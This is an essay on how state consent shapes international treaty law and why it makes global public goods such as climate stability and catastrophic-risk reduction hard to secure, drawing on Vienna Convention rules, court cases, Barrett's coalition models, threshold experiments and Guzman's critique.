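# State Consent in International Law and the Governance of Global Public Goods and Catastrophic Risks

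## How state consent creates international obligations

State consent is a state's agreement to be legally bound by a rule or an institution. International law, the body of rules that governs relations between states, depends on consent to an unusual degree. A national parliament can pass a statute that binds even people who object to it, but no parliament has authority over the world's roughly two hundred states. Their thousands of treaties developed piecemeal through agreements among the governments that wanted them. International law therefore has a consent requirement, the principle that a rule binds a state only if that state has accepted it.

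The requirement of state consent causes little trouble in much of diplomacy. Two countries that want an extradition treaty can conclude one without involving other states. The requirement causes difficulty when an outcome depends on what nearly every state does, as with keeping the climate stable or controlling a pandemic, or on what the single most reckless state does, as with some dangerous technologies. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a system built on consent can handle such problems, whether it is ever right to bind a state that has not agreed, and, less visibly, what consent is.

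Most of the law on how states make, change and leave treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. Pavel (2025) points out in *The ethics of state consent to international law* that its drafters partly wrote down existing custom and partly created new rules. In August 2026 the United Nations listed 119 parties to the convention, well below the total number of states, but the rules that record custom also apply to states that are not parties.

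### One state and one treaty

If a conference is called to draft a treaty limiting catches on the high seas, a state with a large fishing fleet can refuse at the outset by not attending. If it sends delegates, they normally carry "full powers", documents showing that they may act for the state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister does not need them. If someone acts for the state without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

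At the end of a negotiation, the delegates adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state. Under a rule of unanimity, every delegation has to vote yes. Under consensus, the text passes without a vote if no state formally objects. A single government can block the text under either rule, but consensus lets a government stay silent when it would have been reluctant to vote in favour. Guzman (2012) notes in *Against Consent* that conferences in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries decided matters of substance by unanimity, and that consensus is now enough unless states agree on majority voting. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, however, the default at an international conference is adoption by two-thirds of the states present and voting, and the same majority can choose a different procedure. In practice, according to Pavel, multilateral conferences typically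 settle the final draft by consensus.

If the fishing state votes against the treaty and loses, it loses control of the wording but is not bound by it, because adopting a text and being bound by it are separate acts. The gap between them can be long. A United Nations conference adopted the Vienna Convention itself on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but the convention did not come into force until 27 January 1980.

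A state can next refuse by not signing the treaty. A signature can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for this or the negotiators agreed to it. If the treaty also requires ratification, as large multilateral treaties usually do, a state that has signed can still decline to join. Pavel describes signatures as not legally binding, which is right about the treaty's main obligations but slightly too strong overall. Under Article 18, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

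A state usually becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, which means declaring its consent to the other states, usually by depositing a document with an agreed custodian. A state that never signed can often become bound through a single act called accession. Each country decides for itself who must approve a treaty at home, and many treaties stall at this stage. The United States helped negotiate the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, but then declined to ratify it. Pavel explains such cases partly by the fact that foreign-policy officials negotiate treaties while the president and the Senate control ratification. These actors may see the national interest differently, and several of them can block the same treaty. After ratification, a government cannot excuse a breach by citing its own law. It can challenge its ratification on domestic grounds only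 if the ratification broke a fundamental domestic rule about treaty-making in a way that any other state could have seen.

Our state can also ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a clause as applied to itself. Suppose it objects to foreign inspectors boarding its boats. It may make this reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If another party accepts the reservation, the inspection clause is weaker for both states in their dealings with each other, so the fishing state cannot insist on inspecting that party's boats either. If a party objects, the treaty still applies between the two states, without the disputed part of the clause, unless the objecting party definitely declares that it wants no treaty relations with the fishing state. Silence for twelve months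 counts as acceptance. A single treaty may therefore create slightly different obligations between different pairs of states.

States have also made reservations to the Vienna Convention itself. Article 66, which sends disputes about whether a treaty is invalid to the International Court of Justice, arbitration or conciliation, has drawn the most. Pavel quotes Cuba's reservation, which rests on the view that the parties to a dispute should agree on how to settle it. Cuba was willing to accept the Convention, but only if no court could apply it without further consent.

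A ratified treaty must still enter into force. Unless the treaty specifies otherwise, every negotiating state must first consent, which would let our fishing state hold up the treaty for all the others. Drafters can avoid this by requiring a smaller number of ratifications. The treaty can then enter into force without the holdout, but it does not bind that state, whose fleet may go on fishing. The same problem arises whenever the parties want to tighten the limits. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, under Article 40 an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it, and the old version continues to govern relations with that party.

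States are less free to withdraw from a treaty than they are in the earlier steps. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This rule is known as *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". A party may leave on the terms the treaty lays down, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave without the others' agreement only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A change of circumstances justifies withdrawal only in narrow conditions. A government can therefore bind its successors, possibly for decades after it leaves office.

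### Article 34 and two court judgments

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a state that is not a party, unless that state consents. Under the articles that follow, an obligation arises for a third state only if the parties intended it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A right also requires the state's assent, but the law presumes assent until there is some sign to the contrary. Later arguments rely heavily on Article 38, which recognizes that a treaty rule may still come to bind a third state as custom.

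Lawyers usually state the principle in language from two 1920s judgments of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. One of them, the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), concerned an English steamer chartered by a French company. The ship arrived at the Kiel Canal in March 1921 with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany, neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, refused it passage. But the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed in 1919, required it to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany replied that a neutral's right to keep war cargo out was part of the essence of sovereignty, and that it could not have given up this right in advance.

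The Court disagreed. It held that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". It conceded that such a serious restriction was a reason to read an unclear clause narrowly, but found this clause clear. Judges Anzilotti and Huber accepted that a state could make so grave a commitment. They dissented because they thought a state should never be taken to have made one without express words about war.

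In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice considered what a state may do when there is no agreed rule. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court convicted him. France argued that Turkey had jurisdiction only if a rule of international law granted it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

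The Court took Turkey's side on this question and found no rule prohibiting its action. It reasoned that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usages. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", so a state is free to act where no prohibition exists. Even in 1927 this freedom was limited, since the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. The reference to "generally accepted" usages also leaves room for rules that some states have not accepted.

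Guzman illustrates the practical consequences of this default with a river. If no treaty or other rule prevents an upstream state from polluting the water, the downstream state can bribe, shame or threaten it, but the upstream state bargains from the stronger position because it may lawfully keep polluting. The International Court of Justice repeated the *Lotus* view of sources in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, lists President Bedjaoui in 1996 and Judge Simma in 2010 as judges who criticized that view.

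### Four things called consent

In the simplest case, a government reads a rule, wants or at least tolerates it, and ratifies it. Much of what is called consent differs from this.

Delegated consent is a state's prior acceptance of a body or voting procedure whose later decisions bind it even if it is outvoted. A country that joins the United Nations accepts the Charter, which empowers the Security Council to make binding decisions, including ones the country may strongly oppose. Pavel lists Security Council decisions among the obligations that states may acquire without consenting. Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, replies to arguments of this sort that the law made by international organisations still rests indirectly on the treaties that founded them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the state accepted the procedure but not the particular rule. Many disputes about "non-consensual"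 law would be shorter if participants specified whether they meant consent to the procedure or to the rule.

Failing to object is an even weaker form of consent. The twelve-month rule on reservations treats silence as acceptance, and some accounts of custom do the same, so that a state that sees a practice becoming law and says nothing may be taken to agree. Silence is poor evidence of what a government wants, since it may reflect approval, indifference, or a foreign ministry too small to follow every negotiation. The one great merit of treating silence as consent is that a state that wants to refuse must make the effort to object.

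A state's consent can be valid even if it joined a treaty under pressure. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty procured by the unlawful threat or use of force against a state, deprives consent of effect if it came from threats against the state's representative, and lets a state escape a treaty it entered through another state's fraud or bribery, but it does not list hard economic bargaining among these grounds. Guzman gives the example of TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property that developing countries accepted because membership of the World Trade Organization required it. Most would have preferred to live without it, he writes, and compliance has been a persistent problem, but their consent was still valid. Besson's 2016 article sets a more demanding standard, under which consent should be free, fair and informed. TRIPS and the Treaty of Versailles would both be doubtful cases under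 that standard. The *Wimbledon* judges treated Germany's duties under Versailles as ordinary contractual ones, though Germany had signed as the loser of a world war. According to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *S.S. "Wimbledon"* summary, the reparations authorities later refused to let Germany pay the damages.

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules formed by general state practice that states accept as law. A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule from which no state may depart, and any treaty that conflicts with one is void. How far either kind of rule can bind an unwilling state is contested. Soft law consists of standards and recommendations that guide states without legally binding them.

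### Why consent cannot rest on consent

If the consent requirement applied to every rule without exception, it would undermine itself. The argument is short:

1. A rule binds a state only if the state has consented to it.
2. "States must keep the agreements they consent to" is a rule that binds states.
3. By the first premise, it binds only those states that have consented to it.
4. But that act of consent creates an obligation only if some earlier rule makes consent binding, and the same question then arises about the earlier rule.

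At least one rule must bind states that did not consent to it, or no treaty binds anyone. Ratifying the Vienna Convention does not solve this problem, because although Article 26 requires parties to keep their treaties, a state that doubted whether treaties bind would have the same doubt about the Convention.

Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, disagreed with the *Lotus* majority about Turkey's prosecution, arguing that a state's criminal law cannot bind outside its own territory. He called this limit "a postulate upon which the mutual independence of States rests" and did not claim that it came from agreement or custom. On this view, some rules follow from the existence of separate states and do not depend on their consent.

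Besson's 2017 article quotes the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, who considers it incoherent to trace the sources of law themselves to the will of states. Besson agrees, since no state ever consented to the principle that treaties bind. But Murphy distinguishes this from the more modest claim that, given the sources we have, states acquire obligations only by consenting. That claim is coherent. Promises between people work the same way. Nobody promised that promises would bind, yet I have no duty to paint your fence until I promise to.

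Murphy thinks the modest claim is false today, and points to peremptory norms, customs that bind new states, and organisations that legislate for their members. Besson defends it. She counts a state's silence as tacit consent to a custom if the state could have objected, treats an organisation's founding treaty as indirect consent to its decisions, and argues that peremptory norms also arise from treaties and custom. The last reply looks the weakest, because Article 53 requires acceptance by the international community of states "as a whole", which can accept a norm that one state rejects. Much of the rest of their disagreement is about whether silence and delegation count as consent, which neither the treaties nor the regress argument can settle. That argument proves that the duty to keep agreements rests on something other than consent, but it does not show whether a state that never agreed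 to cut its catch or its emissions can have a duty to do so.

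## Why global public goods and catastrophic risks are hard to secure by agreement

A global public good is a benefit that reaches people in all or most countries, that nobody can withhold from any one country, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. If the world's emissions fall, Chad and Norway both get the milder climate whether or not they helped to pay for it, and Norway's enjoyment leaves no less for Chad. Both therefore have a reason to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit while leaving the cost to others. National governments deal with free-riding by taxing people and punishing those who do not pay, but no authority can do that to states. The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), concludes that arrangements between states have to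 be self-enforcing, meaning that each state complies because it would be worse off if it left.

The global commons are areas or resources outside any state's territory, such as the high seas and the atmosphere, that overuse can damage. When one fleet catches a tuna, no other fleet can, so a commons can run out in a way that a public good cannot. The two also differ in whether users can be excluded. Barrett notes that a licensing system could keep boats out of a high-seas fishery, although international law does not permit this. No one could exclude a country from a stable climate, even if the law allowed it. The atmosphere is a commons into which states discharge their emissions, and a stable climate is the public good they get by using it less. Free-riding undermines the management of both commons and public goods.

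### Five types, and how many states each one needs

How much agreement a public good requires depends on how the efforts of different states combine. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts public goods into five types, using cases that include asteroids, polio, climate change and the coordination of international time.

Reducing emissions is a matter of total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so not every state needs to cut. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. An agreement needs the large emitters, which are a small minority of states. It may need more states over time, because cuts raise industry's costs in the states that make them, and polluting production can then move to states that have made no commitments.

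Disease eradication is what Barrett calls a weakest-link good. It requires every state to take part, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox was eradicated even though a single state's refusal could have prevented it. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. International assistance of about $98 million over roughly ten years helped to end it, and the world has since gained about $1.35 billion a year, partly because rich countries could stop vaccinating. The incentives were unusually favorable, because once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one can permanently end its own vaccination costs by eliminating it too. Some poor countries were willing but lacked the means, so others had to help pay. Even with this help, the campaign's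 historians thought that it had only narrowly succeeded.

Asteroid defence requires only a single best effort. If one country can deflect an asteroid and would lose more from an impact than the mission would cost, it has reason to act even if nobody else contributes, so no treaty is necessary. Where no single state's benefit covers the cost, several have to pool their money, as European governments did in 1953 to found the particle physics laboratory CERN. If a good mainly helps poor countries, there may be no state willing to supply it. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. One state's ability to act alone is less welcome when others may not want the result, as with solar geoengineering.

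Controlling weapons requires mutual restraint, which Barrett sums up in *Why Cooperate?* as agreeing what states ought not to do. The agreement has to include every state able to build or use the weapon, which may be a handful while the technology is expensive and nearly all states once it is cheap. As with eradicating a disease, one state can spoil the result. But while the last country with smallpox gains by getting rid of it, being the last to keep a banned weapon gives a country an advantage over everyone who gave theirs up.

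Standards need only coordination. International Civil Aviation Organization rules require air traffic controllers to be proficient in English as well as the local language, and a country whose controllers spoke neither would mostly hurt itself. No fixed number of states has to agree to a standard, because once enough of them use it, the rest gain by adopting it. Sometimes coordination does not even require a meeting. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929, and Sweden in 1967, to match their neighbours.

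The consent requirement is therefore nearly harmless for standards and for most goods that a single best effort can supply. It causes problems where a state can do better by staying out of an agreement, which is usually the case with emissions and weapons and occasionally with disease.

A state may also refuse to join an agreement because it does not want the good. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for stretching the concept of public goods to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, about which people disagree. Anomaly insists on distinguishing outcomes that people collectively desire from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. The distinction matters for judging a refusal, because a free-rider wants the benefit and hopes others will provide it, while a dissenter denies that there is a benefit. The economic models that follow describe only free-riders.

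### Why ten states end up with a treaty of five

Suppose that ten equal states can each cut emissions at a cost of 4.5, and that each cut gives every state, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 4.5, for a net benefit of 5.5. But each state gains only 1 from its own cut, so it is better off by 3.5 if it does not cut, whatever the others do. All ten reason this way, so none cuts and none benefits. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that decentralization is "fatal to the collective good" when states face this dilemma only once.

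Suppose the states can form a treaty that any of them may join, and its members do whatever is best for them as a group. Each cut costs the group 4.5 and brings each member a benefit of 1. A group of four would lose by cutting, so the members cut only if there are at least five of them.

| States that cut | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
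| 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.5 | (none left) |

A coalition lasts if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which borrows the theory from environmental economics, uses the standard term "internal stability" for the first condition. The second is called external stability. A coalition of five meets both. If a member left, the other four would stop cutting, and the leaver's net benefit would fall from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joined, its net benefit would fall from 5 to 1.5. A coalition of six would lose a member, because the other five would keep cutting and the leaver's net benefit would rise from 1.5 to 5.

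The world then gains 27.5, half of the 55 that full cooperation would bring. The five states that do all the work receive 2.5 of this in total, and the five outsiders receive 25.

An obvious fix is a clause under which the treaty lapses unless all ten states take part. A state that left would then lose its 5.5, so it would stay if it believed the others would let the treaty lapse. It has little reason to believe this, because the nine remaining states would each get 4.5 by carrying on and 0 by stopping. Barrett argues in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that a punishment deters only if it is severe and credible, and that severe punishments become less credible as more countries take part, because those who impose them give up more. He points to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which other countries went on to implement after the United States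 had stayed out. The coalition of five survives because, if one member left, the other four would stop, and each member can believe this.

The example is similar to, but simpler than, the two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994). In one, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the conduct of outsiders are determined together. In the other, states face the same problem repeatedly and can use only punishments that they would not later prefer to renegotiate. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Extending the example from ten states to two hundred helps show why. With the same costs and benefits, full cooperation would give each state 195.5, but the stable coalition would still have five members and would capture 2.5 per cent of the possible gain.

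A related, more discouraging result is that treaties attract the most members when cooperation would gain them the least. If the cost of a cut falls from 4.5 to 1.5, full cooperation becomes worth 8.5 to each state, but the stable coalition shrinks to two because two members are now enough to make cutting worthwhile. If the cost rises to 8.5, nine states will sign, but even full cooperation would give each state only 1.5.

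Real treaties tend to have more members than this model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average international environmental agreement has 25 member countries, more than three quarters have over five, and some have well over a hundred. But membership is a poor test of the model, because a treaty can attract many states by requiring little of them. In Kyoto's first period, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The model is more useful as a warning about how much a broad agreement can require of its members. It also assumes that states are identical and can neither pay one another to join nor restrict trade with outsiders. Barrett himself thinks differences between countries can make a public good easier to supply, since those with most to gain can compensate the others.

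### What catastrophe changes

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large, widespread or irreversible that the world could not correct its mistake afterwards. Many researchers define the term by the number of deaths. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) list thresholds including ten million deaths, a tenth of the world's population, and a quarter of it together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Their own review uses a tenth, or a change in humanity's future course, and reserves "existential risk" for extinction or irreversible worldwide collapse. They concede that the numbers are arbitrary. In law, the possibility of correction matters more than the exact toll, because states usually improve their agreements after they see them fail.

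In the ten-state example, each cut helps a little, and a treaty that is too weak can be tightened later. Some harms, however, occur only when the total crosses a threshold. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), the climate scientist Johan Rockström writes that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets run a high risk of tipping once warming passes 1.5°C, and that this would commit future generations to ten metres of sea-level rise. The rise would be slow, but no later treaty could stop it. A state that holds out for ten years over a fishing quota can usually repair the damage by giving way in the eleventh, but delay in cutting emissions may make the loss of an ice sheet irreversible.

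States also cannot learn by trial and error, because the worst catastrophes are so rare. COVID-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, and even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is 5.4 per cent of the world's population at the time. Sundaram and Mani list only two events that killed at least 10 per cent: the Black Death and a much-disputed prehistoric collapse in human numbers linked to the eruption of Mount Toba. With so few cases to study, experts disagree widely about the risks. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilization-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. Some of the gap exists because these are different events, but the range of estimates still lets a government that does not want to pay choose one that suits it.

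Sundaram and Mani cite an argument by Boyd and Wilson that reducing catastrophic risk is a global public good whose main beneficiaries are future generations. This makes free-riding worse. In the ten-state example, suppose that each cut is still worth 1 to every state, but that 0.6 of this goes to people born later and today's governments count only the remaining 0.4. If all ten states cut, each government now sees a gain of 4 for a cost of 4.5, so none will sign, although each cut is worth 10 to the world. No state is free-riding on another in this case. The agreement fails because the governments ignore the benefits to future people, who would object but have no say in the negotiations.

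### Does the fear of a threshold make people cooperate?

A threshold for catastrophe might also help. If everyone knows exactly where it is, each participant can see that its own contribution decides whether the group crosses it. Economists have tested this with groups of students in games played for real money.

Most of these experiments are based on one that Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes a game in which each of six players received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The players could not talk to each other. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, while a player in a group that paid nothing could expect €4, but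 only five of the ten groups reached the target. Milinski's team also ran versions with a 50 and a 10 per cent risk of loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 per cent version, reports that most groups across Milinski's three versions failed. This is less surprising, because at a 50 per cent risk a player in a group that pays nothing can expect €20, the same as a player who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds.

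Barrett blames the failures at 90 per cent risk on the players' inability to communicate. States can negotiate, and a treaty changes their incentives. Suppose that five players sign one and the sixth refuses. The five can commit themselves to pay €84 in total, or €16.80 each. The holdout must then choose between paying the missing €36, which leaves it €4, and paying nothing, which leaves it a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, also worth €4 on average. Barrett assumes that it pays. Both options are worth less than the €20 it would have kept as a member, so a treaty of all six holds together. The outsider is worst off here, whereas it was best off in the ten-state example. The argument depends on the five being able to bind themselves before the sixth moves, which Barrett justifies mainly by the rule that treaties must be kept.

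Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, put them in forty groups of ten, and gave them instructions that did not mention climate. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

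When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than he or she had pledged. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, all of which suffered it after a computerized wheel was spun. Players in these groups had proposed and pledged more than those in the successful groups. With only the threshold uncertain, they proposed an average of 166 chips per group and pledged about 16 each, but contributed fewer than eight each.

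The difference lies in how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth player's fifteenth chip costs €1 and saves that player €15. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip inside that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the 5 cents the buyer receives for any chip. An expensive chip then costs €1 and returns 20 cents to its buyer but €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

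Narrowing the range raises the value of a chip, so buying should become worthwhile again once the range is small enough. At these prices, that point is a range of 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by 95 cents. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students in five treatments. With a range of 145 to 155 chips, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided catastrophe. The shift occurs near the predicted point, but four groups out of ten is still a poor record when everyone knew the threshold to within a few chips.

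Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) also found, in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, that groups with no threshold bought 49 chips on average, while groups with an uncertain one bought 77. Fear of catastrophe made people contribute more, but not nearly enough to prevent it. The results for the known threshold and for the range of 100 to 200 match across all three papers, so these are almost certainly the same groups reported three times. The contrast between the two conditions is stark, but it rests on fewer students than the number of publications suggests.

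In an independent Australian experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*) again used groups of six, ten rounds and a $40 stake, with proposals and pledges before rounds one and six. Players in a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent reached it. Of those told only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 per cent contributed $120. Groups contributed an average of $119 when they knew the threshold and $101.40 when they did not, close to the €121.20 and €101.40 in an earlier study by Dannenberg and colleagues with the same two treatments.

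Hurlstone and his colleagues also tested an early warning. At the halfway point, some groups learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 40 per cent of these contributed at least $120. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and 70 per cent did. With ten groups per treatment, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent is not statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups that received the more precise warning paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them safe. Better climate science may therefore help negotiators, but only if it is very precise and arrives while there is still time to act.

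### From students to states

Students playing with €40 differ from governments, whose decisions usually need the approval of several institutions. Most of the players also had equal stakes, while states differ greatly in wealth and in what they could lose. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were anonymous and played once for real, after five practice rounds with changing partners, so they couldn't build reputations or retaliate as states can when they deal with one another for decades.

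Some of these differences should make cooperation easier for states, which have long acquaintance with one another and can talk. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni's team in which rich players began with an advantage assigned by the software. Without communication, they continued to contribute much less than the poor players. When players could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups avoided catastrophe. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 study, found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but did not change the behaviour of genuine free-riders. The others in a group of six can sometimes make up for a free-rider, but other states cannot do so when the risk comes from a weapon or a pathogen.

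Van Aaken (2018), in *Behavioral Aspects of the International Law of Global Public Goods*, nevertheless argues that experiments on individuals can help lawyers design better treaties. That seems right for comparisons between treatments, such as a known threshold against an unknown one, where the same kind of player faces two sets of incentives. It is much less plausible for the success rates themselves, so the experiments are not good evidence that states facing a known threshold would avoid it eight times in ten.

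One feature of the laboratory experiments probably makes them overstate how well governments would cooperate. The students who failed to pay lost the money themselves, usually within the hour. Hauser and colleagues, who were mainly interested in voting, designed a game in which the losses fall on later players instead. That is closer to the position of a government deciding today about an ice sheet.

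## The argument that the consent requirement blocks solutions

Free-riding and disregard for future people would make these problems hard under any legal system. Guzman argues that the consent requirement makes them harder still, because a state that would lose from a rule can refuse it however much the others would gain. His argument has six steps:

1. International law binds a state only to rules it has accepted, so every affected state may refuse a new rule.
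2. A government refuses a rule that it expects to leave its state worse off.
3. The only rules that can pass are therefore those that leave no affected state worse off.
4. Many rules would bring states as a group more than they cost, but would leave at least one state worse off.
5. The winners can sometimes pay the losers to agree, but such bargains are often too difficult to strike.
6. The consent requirement therefore blocks many rules that would do more good than harm.

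Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They call it a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. The consent requirement allows only Pareto improvements. It also favours the status quo, since the present rules stay in place unless everybody agrees to change them.

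States still agree easily to some treaties. Before 1874, a letter crossing several countries needed stamps for each of them. The treaty that founded the Universal Postal Union let each country keep the postage it collected and required it to deliver foreign mail. Every country gained, and nearly all have joined. Consent is harder to obtain when the gains are uneven.

### Four winners and one loser

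Suppose five states are considering a limit on a pollutant. Four would each gain 10 from cleaner air, while the fifth, whose factories would have to change, would lose 15. The limit would produce a net gain of 25, but the fifth state refuses to consent and nothing changes.

The other four can offer to pay the fifth. It would need at least 15, or 3.75 from each of them, to be no worse off, and each of the four would still be 6.25 better off. Guzman relies here on the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is easy enough, people will reach the outcome with the largest total gain even when everyone has to agree.

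But the fifth state has no reason to settle for 15. It can hold out for anything up to 40, the point at which the other four would gain nothing.

| Payment to the fifth state | Fifth state's result | Result for each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 27.5 | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| 40 | 25 | 0 |

A payment of 20 gives all five states an equal gain. A payment of 27.5 divides the net gain equally between the fifth state and the other four as a bloc. Each side can call its preferred figure an equal split, and they may argue for years while the pollution continues. The four also have to decide who pays, and the payment is itself a small public good. Any two of them could cover the minimum by paying 7.5 each and still come out ahead, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

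Hidden information can prevent a deal even if the four act together. Suppose only the fifth state knows that its loss is 15, and the others think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is 5. If the four offer 15, the fifth will accept and they will keep 25. If they offer 5, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping 35, which is worth 28 on average. So they offer 5, the fifth state refuses, and the five miss out on a rule that would have left them 25 better off in total. Asking the fifth state what it would lose does not help, because a state that would lose 5 also has reason to say 15. The four also cannot plan to raise their offer after a refusal, because a state with the smaller loss would then refuse the first offer to get the second.

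Larger groups have more of these difficulties. Guzman gives the example of trade talks. After the Second World War, 23 states could reach agreement, but by 2012 talks among more than 150 had stalled. Trade talks also count against his argument, however, because states made large gains under the consent requirement when they had plenty to exchange. Over eight rounds, each needing every participant's consent, industrialized countries cut their average tariffs from about 40 per cent to less than 4 per cent.

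Instead of paying cash, states can trade concessions on different issues, which negotiators call issue linkage. If access to the four states' markets is worth 20 to the fifth and costs the four 8 in total, they can offer it in return for the fifth's agreement to the pollution rule. The fifth then gains 5 overall, and the four share a gain of 32. But the four could also threaten to withdraw market access that the fifth already has and values at 18. The fifth would sign to avoid the greater loss, and the treaty would have every state's consent even though it left the fifth 15 worse off than before.

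Guzman thinks the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property fits either description. Repeated attempts to strengthen intellectual property rights had failed because developing countries benefited from weak ones. Rich countries then moved the issue into the talks that created the World Trade Organization, where they could offer trade concessions in return. The agreement can also be seen less favorably, because the new organization was to replace the old trading system, so a country that rejected TRIPS would have lost its existing trade arrangement.

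### Iceland's fish and Canada's turbot

His main case is ocean fishing. In 1958 the first United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea acknowledged that modern fishing put some stocks at risk. But states with large fleets gained from open access, and every state had a reason to free-ride. One treaty from the conference let all states fish the high seas with "reasonable regard" for others. Another recognized that coastal states had a "special interest" in nearby stocks, but gave them little more than a right to negotiate with the countries whose boats fished there. Letting an international organization set quotas would have faced the same difficulty, because a state could do better by staying out.

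Iceland soon stopped waiting for agreement and claimed exclusive fishing rights up to twelve miles from its coast. It cut the lines of British boats that ignored the claim, boarded ships and arrested fishermen. Britain accepted the twelve-mile limit in 1961. In 1972 Iceland extended its claim to fifty miles. The International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974, and Iceland responded the next year by claiming two hundred miles, which Britain eventually accepted too.

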